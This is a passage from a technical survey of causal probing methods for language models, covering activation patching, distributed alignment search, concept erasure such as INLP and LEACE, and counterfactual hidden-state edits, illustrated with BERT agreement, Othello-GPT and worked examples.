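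They also varied the amount of pretraining on colours while keeping the later stages fixed, which gave 41 models for each size of cube. Probe accuracy correlated with the improvement from reinforcement learning at 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3. Without the models that had the lowest probe accuracy, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.84. However, extra pretraining could help a model in ways unrelated to how well it encodes the colours. A cleaner comparison is between the ordinary models and those that learned colours and moves together, since both trained on the same cubes and solutions. The extra task could still have changed more than the encoding of the colours, so the result makes a causal link plausible but doesn't establish one.

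A model can also perform well without representing the variables that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, a simple function of the masses and distances in the simulation. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

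The model's design was partly responsible. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave transformers continuous coordinates instead of dividing space into thousands of separate tokens, and added noise to the training inputs. Models that could use only the most recent positions then learned to represent forces, while those with a long context fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, which also predicts the next position. The same physical process can therefore lead to different representations, so a finding about what the data cause a model to encode may not hold for a different architecture.

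### Closer to natural text

It is often unclear what the alternative rules would be for natural language. Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. Without an answer, there is no $M'$ for the probe to use. Researchers have instead tried to build more natural-looking text around a variable they control.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, did this with truth. Each training example contained two short statements, such as one giving a country's capital and one giving a person's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both were correct, and otherwise both had random endings. A model that works out whether the first statement is true can better predict how the second will end. When there are many possible endings, the saving is

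$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho) \log_2 (1-\rho)$$

bits per example, which is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$.

Even this small incentive was enough for the model to learn to encode truth. At $\rho = 0.99$, a one-layer transformer memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and a linear probe could separate true from false statements after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised ending when the first statement was false, which lowered its loss. The truth encoding also appeared at $\rho = 0.999$, though later. Making every training statement true removed both the incentive and the encoding. Small transformers trained on English sentences about one type of fact at a time showed a similar sequence.

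To argue that real text provides the same incentive, they analysed news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect support, because the labels record whether an event happened, and an article can truthfully report that several events did not happen.

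Researchers can also add a latent variable to ordinary prose. This builds on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which used strings of symbols from processes that switch at random between a few unobserved states. Linear regression could recover, from a transformer's hidden states, the probability that an ideal observer would give to each unobserved state.

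In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma 2 2B write ordinary text while adding one of eight unrelated vectors to its hidden states at each token. The active vector, which was the latent variable, stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new model with 110 million parameters then trained on the text alone. A comparison model trained on text made with the same eight vectors, but there the active vector could change to any of the other seven.

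Linear regression recovered an ideal observer's probabilities for the ring text with an $R^2$ of 0.49 from the first model and 0.41 from the comparison model. In Jin and Rinard's notation, these are $\text{acc}(M, M)$ and $\text{acc}(M', M)$, with $R^2$ in place of accuracy. The difference of 0.08 is a mediated effect measured by training the comparison model. The difference disappeared on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the order of the ring can't help.

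The alternative process was easy to define because Jerpelea had added the variable. The experiment shows that a model can pick up a latent variable from realistic text, but the variables that produce ordinary English remain unknown. Jerpelea also did not intervene on the trained model's hidden states.

A third approach is to draw facts from a known causal model and ask a language model to write them up. *CasualSynth* (2026) reports that language models tend to replace the facts they are given with what they learned in pretraining. Its method extracts the facts from each finished text and sends corrections back to the language model. A probing study would need a similar check, because otherwise the text could reflect the language model's assumptions while the probe's labels reflected the causal model.

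## Paired inputs that differ in one property

Researchers who know exactly how a network's training data was generated still have to test which parts of its hidden states affect its answers. One way is to run the network on two inputs that differ only in the property under study, which linguists call a minimal pair. For example, "the boy with the keys" and "the boys with the keys" differ only in the subject's number. Copying part of the hidden state from one run into the other then shows how much of the change in the answer can pass through that part.

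### Building the pairs

Many grammar benchmarks pair a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The author near the senators is good" and "The author near the senators are good", and check whether the model finds the first more probable. Experiments that copy hidden states between sentences need pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but lead to different answers. To build *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) turned an existing benchmark into templates that produce such pairs. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The original tests had fewer than 50 items each, but the templates produced 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per task.

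The two sentences in a pair should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) therefore used only single-token subjects and verbs when it built pairs from 80 Wikipedia sentences. It also changed past-tense verbs to the present tense, because a form like "locked" is the same for singular and plural subjects.

Paired inputs can easily differ in more than the intended property. The pairs in *Beyond Patching* (2026) include "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias", where the determiner changes along with the noun. Such a pair still tests number, but it can't show which of the two words the network relied on. In CausalGym, a pair could differ in both noun and number, as with "minister" and "senators". *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) rebuilt these pairs so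 that only the number changed, and found that changing the noun but not its number had no effect on the verb on average. The extra difference was harmless in this case, though the original pairs could not have shown that.

Switching from one input in the pair to the other also has to change the model's answer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical score of 2 to 3 for the contrast between singular and plural sentences when agreement is easy, and close to 0 when a distracting noun makes agreement hard. Dividing by a total change near zero gives meaningless shares, so it is safer to average the changes over many pairs before dividing.

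### Copying one component

The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and save the hidden states at the same layer and position. Call them $h_b$ for the base input, which will receive the edit, and $h_s$ for the source input.
2. Apply a probe to both hidden states and record how far its reading shifts.
3. Run the base input again, but replace one component of $h_b$ with its value from $h_s$. If the component lies along a direction $a$ of length 1, the edited state is

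$$h' = h_b + \left(a^\top h_s - a^\top h_b\right) a$$

4. Let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the change in the output with the change from switching the whole input.

This is the interchange intervention described earlier, often called activation patching. Some edits don't need a second input, but a copied value has the advantage that the network produced it for a real sentence.

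In this invented example, the answer margin is the log probability of "locks" minus that of "lock", so it is positive when BERT gives the singular verb a higher probability. A positive probe score also indicates singular.

| Run | Probe score | Answer margin | Share of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boy" | +4.0 | +3.0 | 0% |
| "boy", with the component copied from "boys" | −4.0 | −0.5 | 70% |
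| "boys" | −4.0 | −2.0 | 100% |

Switching the input changes the margin by 5.0, and copying the component changes it by 3.5. The component therefore accounts for $3.5/5.0 = 70\%$ of the change. The rest must depend on other directions in the same hidden state or on other positions in the sentence.

The probe's score reaches −4.0 because the example uses the probe's own weights as the direction to copy. This makes $\theta^\top h' = \theta^\top h_s$, so the probe must give the same score as on the source. Testing whether the edit changed the encoding of number requires a separately trained probe.

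### Why the shares need not sum to 100%

The components' shares can sum to more than 100%, because information often passes through several components in turn and each gets credit for the same change. A share of 70% for one component therefore doesn't limit the others to a total of 30%. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying the hidden states at every position of any one layer reproduces the total change exactly, provided that the two inputs line up. Each of BERT's 12 layers would then have a share of 100%, for a sum of 1,200%.

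The sum can also be too small. Suppose two components both encode the subject's number, and BERT switches to "lock" only if both encode a plural subject. Copying either one alone changes nothing, but copying both produces the whole change. Components can also have opposite effects, so that one has a share of 120% and another −20%.

Vig and colleagues compared separate and joint effects in their study of gender bias. They used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, and replaced each profession with "man" or "woman", as in the example with the nurse. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the model learned the bias during training.

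They then copied the activations of individual neurons at the position of the profession. Copying 4% of the neurons had the same effect as copying all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is partly expected, because replacing the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is almost the same as changing the word. The pairs also differ in more than gender, since replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the profession too.

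When Vig and colleagues copied the neurons one at a time, the effects summed to only 4.0, far less than the joint effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify one another. Part of the gap may come from the scale, however, because they measured proportional changes in the ratio of "he" to "she". If two neurons each multiply this ratio by 5, each has an effect of 4, but together they multiply it by 25, an effect of 24. In logarithms the two contributions would add up exactly, which is a good reason to use answer margins. (Vig and colleagues do say that their results held with other measures of bias.)

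The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Copying the attention of 10 heads from the same sentence with "he" instead of "she" matched the effect of copying all 144. The separate effects summed to within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2, so the heads worked mostly independently.

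### Learning which direction to copy

A direction to copy can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average hidden states for singular and plural subjects. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the direction from its effect on the output. It starts with a random direction, copies along it for many training pairs, and adjusts it to make the source's answer more likely. The network's weights stay frozen. For a single direction, the loss is

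$$-\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log p_a(y_s \mid b, s)$$

where $y_s$ is the correct answer for the source $s$, and $p_a$ is the network's probability after copying along $a$ from $s$ into the base $b$. DAS can also learn several directions at once. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes this as rotating the hidden state, swapping some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back.

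Arora and colleagues compared DAS with other methods on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their score is the change in the answer margin, so the copy in the invented example would score 3.5. For each method, they took the score at the best position in each layer and averaged these scores over the layers.

Because DAS trains on the model's output, it might find a direction that produces the desired answer even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. To check this, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced the two correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", so the correct answer might be "dog" for a singular subject and "give" for a plural one. The network is unlikely to have already learned this rule. The control gap is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the arbitrary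 one.

| Direction | Effect, Pythia 1B | Control gap, Pythia 1B | Effect, Pythia 6.9B | Control gap, Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Largest variance (PCA) | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effects, but linear probes had larger control gaps in both of these models. Much of DAS's advantage therefore came from its ability to produce arbitrary answers. It even found directions that had an effect in an untrained model. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control, replacing the correct answers with arbitrary tokens.

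Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the code released for the comparison swapped the token positions of the base and the source, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this, the probes and the difference in means did much better on those tasks, though DAS still had the largest effects. So the table probably exaggerates the lead of DAS.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

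A copied component can also carry properties other than the intended one. The benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with facts about cities, people and other entities. Suppose a researcher wants to copy only the continent from "Tokyo is a large city" into a prompt about Paris. After the copy, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages the success rates on these two kinds of test.

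In Llama 2 7B, copying the entire hidden state scored 40.5% on entities that weren't in the training data, because it tends to change every attribute at once. DAS scored 56.5%, and a version of DAS that also trained on keeping the other attributes unchanged scored 60.1%. The gap between the two versions was larger on new prompts (57.3% and 65.6%). All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and its language, which suggests the difficulty lies in the model's representations rather than in any one method.

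Newer benchmarks build on this design. *MIB* (2025) compares the network with a proposed causal model of the task and checks whether the same intervention on both gives the same answer. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) used MIB's multiple-choice and RAVEL tasks to test a method that describes hidden states by local regions instead of global directions. It outperformed the unsupervised alternatives and was often competitive with supervised ones such as DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) scores entries by how often a copy produces the expected change in behaviour, and some entries beat DAS. But a method can score higher without finding what the network uses, because a copy can produce the expected answer through a process the network doesn't normally use.

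### The dormant-pathway objection

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs, so only the third determines the output in those runs.

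With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two numbers, changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had copied the third number, but the third number hasn't changed. This happens because copying along the mixed direction turns the inputs' difference in the disconnected first number into a change in the dormant second number.

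Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The source prompt had the names in the opposite order in the first sentence. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the names in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The block has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. They also trained a direction on the full hidden state of the same layer.

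Their score divides the change in the margin between the two names by the original margin, so 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. (The copy in the invented example would score $3.5/3.0 \approx 117\%$ on this measure.)

| Location | Everything copied | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
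| Full hidden state | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The direction learned in the feed-forward block had a large effect, although copying the whole block had almost none, and most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. The direction learned in the full hidden state kept most of its effect without that part. Makelov and colleagues regard the first direction as an "interpretability illusion" and accept the second as a faithful representation of the order of the names.

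Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, defend it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that hidden states naturally vary in directions the next layer ignores, so a good representation can have a disconnected part too. Their example is $(0, 0, 1)$, a direction in the small network that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Copying with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

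That result depends on the length of the vector. The formula for copying assumes a direction of length 1. When $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is rescaled to that length, the hidden state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their case, but here it removes the problem. However, the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ reduces to the same rescaled vector, so it passes the test too. The small network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

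Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Copying along the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A score based on margins can be high even when the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components often share a task, so one that moves the margin by almost half is still important. This argument is reasonable for a component the network uses, but copying the whole feed-forward block moved the margin slightly the wrong way. The learned direction therefore seems unlikely to show what the block contributes in normal runs, though it does show what the network could do if something activated that direction.

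### Comparing a direction with the whole hidden state

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how part of a hidden state can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the answer margin, with the sign chosen so that a positive effect moves the answer towards the source's. For small changes, copying along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

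$$(w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects sum to $w^\top \Delta$, the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the other directions together have a negative effect. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, copying everything has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. A method that rewards larger effects will choose the halfway direction, even though copying along it partly moves the state in a way that changing the input doesn't.

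They tested this in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last hidden state before the output, copying the entire state produces exactly the total change. DAS produced a larger change in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3. When they trained the same starting directions to match the total change instead, the median difference was 3%. The excess therefore came mainly from DAS's training objective.

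DAS also produced a larger change than copying the whole hidden state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations inside the six smallest models. At a verb in one film review, copying the whole state produced 9% of the total change, while the direction DAS learned produced 86%. Nearly all of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights fixed. The learned direction had increased the last word's attention to the verb, which copying the whole state did not do.

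They recommend reporting the effect of any learned direction alongside the effect of copying the whole hidden state at the same location. Suppose that in the invented example, copying the whole state at the verb's position moves the margin from +3.0 to −1.0, or 80% of the total change. A component with a 70% share is within that limit. A learned direction that moved the margin to −4.0 would have a 140% share, and the extra 60 points would not be evidence that the network relies on it more. A share within the limit doesn't prove that a direction is the right one. In the small network, the misleading direction and the real one both have exactly the same effect as copying the whole state.

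## Editing hidden states with a probe

Copying part of a hidden state requires a second input that differs in the right way. A probe can be used to edit the hidden state without one, because the probe's weights give the direction to move the state to change the probe's prediction.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tried this with an LSTM language model that often chose the wrong verb form when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's activations. On sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. So the researchers paused the model just after the subject and moved its activations a small step towards the correct label:

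$$h' = h - \eta \, \nabla_h L(g(h), z)$$

Here $L$ is the error of the probe $g$, $z$ is the correct number, and the step size $\eta$ was 0.5. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

Before the edit, the model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". After the edit, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability, while the probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain is a net improvement of three sentences. The second is a net improvement of 18 out of 369.

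The edit shows that number information written into the hidden state at the subject can affect the choice of verb several words later. It isn't a way to build a better model, because it used the correct answer. To test whether a model relies on information it already has, researchers can remove that information instead.

### Erasing a property

The simplest erasure removes the one direction that a linear probe reads. Let $w$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The edited state is

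$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\, w$$

For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, then $h \cdot w = 2.6$ and $h' = (1.44, -1.08)$. The weighted sum $h' \cdot w$ is 0, as it is for every edited state, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them.

A new probe may still find the property in other directions. Iterative nullspace projection deals with this by repeating the edit:

1. Train a linear probe on the hidden states.
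2. Remove its direction from all of them.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Applying the saved projections in order then erases the property from any new hidden state. When Lasri and colleagues used this method to erase grammatical number from BERT's hidden states at nouns, it removed 17 to 70 of the 768 directions, depending on the layer.

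Removing that many directions can also remove other information. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that prevents every linear probe from beating a constant guess. It proves that an edit does this exactly when it makes the average hidden state the same for every label. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average score on singular subjects equals its score on the average singular state, and the same holds for plural subjects. If the two average states are the same, the probe's average scores are too. With a convex loss, such as log loss, scores that vary around that shared average can't have a lower expected loss than giving the average every time.

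For a property with two values, the general formula in the paper reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states, $\delta$ is the difference between the two labels' averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states (assumed to be invertible). The edit moves each state along $\delta$, and uses the covariance to decide how far.

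Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. Singular and plural subjects are equally common, and their hidden states average $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Across both groups, the two numbers have variances of 3 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Setting the first number to 0 would make the averages equal, with a mean squared change of 3. LEACE instead replaces the first number with the second. This also makes the averages equal, but the mean squared change is only 2, because the edit keeps the part of the first number that is predictable from the second.

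Making the two groups' averages equal doesn't remove all information about the property. A nonlinear probe may still find it, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the groups differently. Suppose a probe's scores are −1, −1 and 2 for three singular subjects and 0 for every plural one. Both groups average 0, yet the plural subject has the higher score in two out of three comparisons. The paper also discusses stricter methods, such as those that aim to make the hidden states statistically independent of the property.

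### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used iterative nullspace projection to find out which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They hid a word from BERT, erased one property from the last hidden state at its position, and checked whether BERT could still predict the word. As a control, they erased as many random directions as it took to erase the property.

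| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 71.2% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 78.3% | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 84.4% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
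| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Probes predicted whether a word started a phrase about as accurately as they predicted which of 12 parts of speech it was. But erasing the phrase-start information from BERT's hidden states lowered its word-prediction accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, while erasing the part-of-speech information lowered it by almost 24. In a version of the experiment where the word was left unmasked in BERT's input, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word-prediction accuracy after erasure was close to zero ($p = 0.87$).

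With only six properties, that test could have detected only a very strong relationship. The probe accuracies should also be compared with always guessing the most common label, which would score 86.1% for named entities but only 31.8% for the 12 parts of speech. The named-entity probe therefore learned much less than its 90.7% accuracy suggests. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because the probes beat guessing by about 25 points and erasing the boundaries still made little difference.

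In the first row, erasing grammatical roles ruined word prediction, but so did erasing random directions as a control, so the result isn't evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. With 41 labels, each round could remove up to 41 directions, and 20 rounds left almost nothing of the hidden state.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the edits had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra vector and retrained the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy at predicting words rose to 66.5%, higher than before the erasure. But the correct part of speech is a strong clue to a hidden word, and BERT previously had to infer it. Adding the label could therefore have made up for other information that the edit destroyed.

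The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more convincing evidence. Erasing part of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced words such as "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", as we would expect if it had lost information about which kind of word belongs in the gap.

Later layers can sometimes recover a property after an edit. When the input words were not masked, erasing part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers made probes on later layers only 6 to 13 points less accurate. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which instead erases the property from every layer in turn.

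### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Lasri and colleagues used erasure to find where BERT keeps the number information it needs for agreement. They erased number either at the subject or at the masked verb, one layer at a time, and measured how far BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form fell:

| Layer | Erased at the subject | Erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 32 points | 4 points |
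| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Erasing random directions lowered performance by at most 1 point in any layer above the word vectors. BERT therefore depends on the subject's hidden state in the lower layers and on the verb's in the upper ones.

In layer 8, neither edit did much harm, although BERT still needed the subject's number. By then the information was probably in more than one place, so erasing one copy left others. Another experiment supports this. Stopping the verb's position from attending directly to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, but stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words.

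Although probes can read number at the masked verb by the middle layers, erasing it there made almost no difference until layer 9.

BERT also encodes the grammatical number of nouns and verbs in different directions. Erasing directions learned from verbs had no effect at the subject, and erasing directions learned from nouns had no effect at the masked verb. This is also a useful control, because it shows that removing directions that encode number elsewhere doesn't damage BERT in general.

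### Reflecting a state across the probe's boundary

A counterfactual edit makes a hidden state encode a different value instead of no value. With one linear probe, we can reflect the state across the probe's boundary:

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{\theta^\top h + b}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta$$

This reverses the sign of the probe's score. For example, a score of +4, meaning a confident "singular", becomes −4, an equally confident "plural". The part of the hidden state at right angles to $\theta$ stays the same.

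Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, extended this to several directions with a method called AlterRep. It first uses iterative nullspace projection to find perpendicular directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ of length 1 that encode the property. The edited state is then

$$h' = h_N + \alpha\, s \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lvert w_i \cdot h \rvert\, w_i$$

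where $h_N$ is what remains of the state after erasure, and $s$ is +1 or −1 depending on the value we want to write. The researchers used $m = 8$ and $\alpha = 4$. A component of −1.5 would therefore become +6 if the new value is positive, which is a much larger change than a plain reflection.

They studied whether BERT represents where a relative clause ends. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" comes after the relative clause "the officers love" and should agree with "skater". If an edit makes BERT treat the verb's position as inside the clause, BERT should be more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers". They found the eight directions using only past-tense sentences, where verbs don't show number, to keep the edit from changing grammatical number directly.

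The edit worked as predicted in the middle layers, raising the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit lowered that probability by only 2 points, but it started at just 8%. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, this second edit lowered the probability by up to 16 points. Neither edit had a significant effect when the two nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Edits along random directions caused small changes that didn't fit the predictions.

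Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer of BERT, but editing that information had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well. So BERT seems to represent relative clauses partly in a general way and partly in a way specific to each type.

### Following the probe's gradient

Reflecting a hidden state across the probe's decision boundary requires the boundary to be flat. For a nonlinear probe, or a property more complex than a binary choice, researchers can instead adjust the hidden state by following the probe's gradient, as Giulianelli and colleagues did, and continue until the probe predicts the new value.

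Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used this method to change how BERT represents a sentence's structure. Their probes predicted a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree or the distance between two words in it. They changed BERT's hidden states in small steps to bring the probe's output closer to the tree they wanted, and stopped when 5,000 steps in a row had brought no improvement.

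Each test sentence had two valid structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", the missing word could be "were", if she saw both of them falling, or "was", if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause. An edit towards either structure is therefore meant to shift BERT's prediction towards a different correct word, not an incorrect one.

The edits changed the predictions of a BERT model trained to fill in missing words, in ways that fitted the new structure. They did not do so in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, although probes could read sentence structure well from that model too. The question-answering model might not use this information, or might use it in a form the probes didn't capture.

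*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied gradient edits to a model of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

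A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained model, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes never got below 20% on the trained model, so Li and colleagues concluded that its representation of the board was nonlinear. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a linear probe might do better with different labels, such as whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

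To test whether the model used this representation, they changed the represented state of one square at a time. They took the hidden state at the latest move and adjusted it along the probe's gradient until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. Editing a single layer wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on earlier moves, whose hidden states still reflected the original board. So they edited the fourth layer, let the model compute the next layer, edited that one, and continued through the last layer.

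The test compares the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the model's top $N$ predictions. Each illegal move among the predictions counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from them. Over 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the model averaged 0.12 errors after the edit. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the edited boards.

The researchers also tested 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the average was even lower, at 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is particularly strong evidence that the edit changed something the model uses to work out legal moves, because the model can't have memorised which moves follow such a board. The researchers edited five layers together, so the experiment can't show which of them matter.

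### Using the model's own output instead of a probe

Edits that rely on a probe inherit its mistakes. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this by taking the gradient from the language model's own output. Their method, called HDMI, needs two possible next words, such as "locks" and "lock". It repeatedly moves the hidden state in the direction that raises the score of the new word relative to the original one:

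$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \alpha \, \nabla_h \left(\phi_{\text{lock}} - \phi_{\text{locks}}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is a word's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The experiments used 30 steps with $\alpha = 1$, mostly on the final layer. There the gradient is simply the difference between the two words' output vectors.

Including the original word is important. Suppose the output vector for "lock" is $u$ and the one for "locks" is $2u$. Moving the hidden state along $u$ then raises the score of "locks" twice as much as the score of "lock".

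After each edit, the researchers used separately trained probes to measure completeness, meaning how fully the subject's number had changed, and selectivity, meaning how little another property had changed. The other property was the number of a noun in a phrase such as "with the keys". Reliability combines the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. On sentences from Linzen's agreement dataset, the results for Llama 3 8B were:

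| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| HDMI, raising only the new word | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Probe gradient, many steps (PGD) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Probe gradient, one step (FGSM) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

HDMI also did well on most CausalGym tasks, but on one task with Llama its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

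We think these results are weak evidence about whether a model uses grammatical number. In a probe-based edit, researchers change the hidden state so that the probe's prediction changes, then check whether the model's output changes too. With HDMI, they choose the edit to change the output, so the new verb can't count as evidence, and they can only test whether the probe's prediction also changes. A change in that prediction is hardly surprising at the final layer, because a probe for the subject's number could succeed just by detecting which verb form the model is about to produce. The test would be more informative in earlier layers, before the verb form is settled.

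### What erasure and counterfactual edits can show

Suppose in our running example, the subject's number adds 2.5 to the answer margin when singular and subtracts 2.5 when plural. Everything else in the sentence adds 0.5.

| Sentence | No edit | Number erased | Number reversed |
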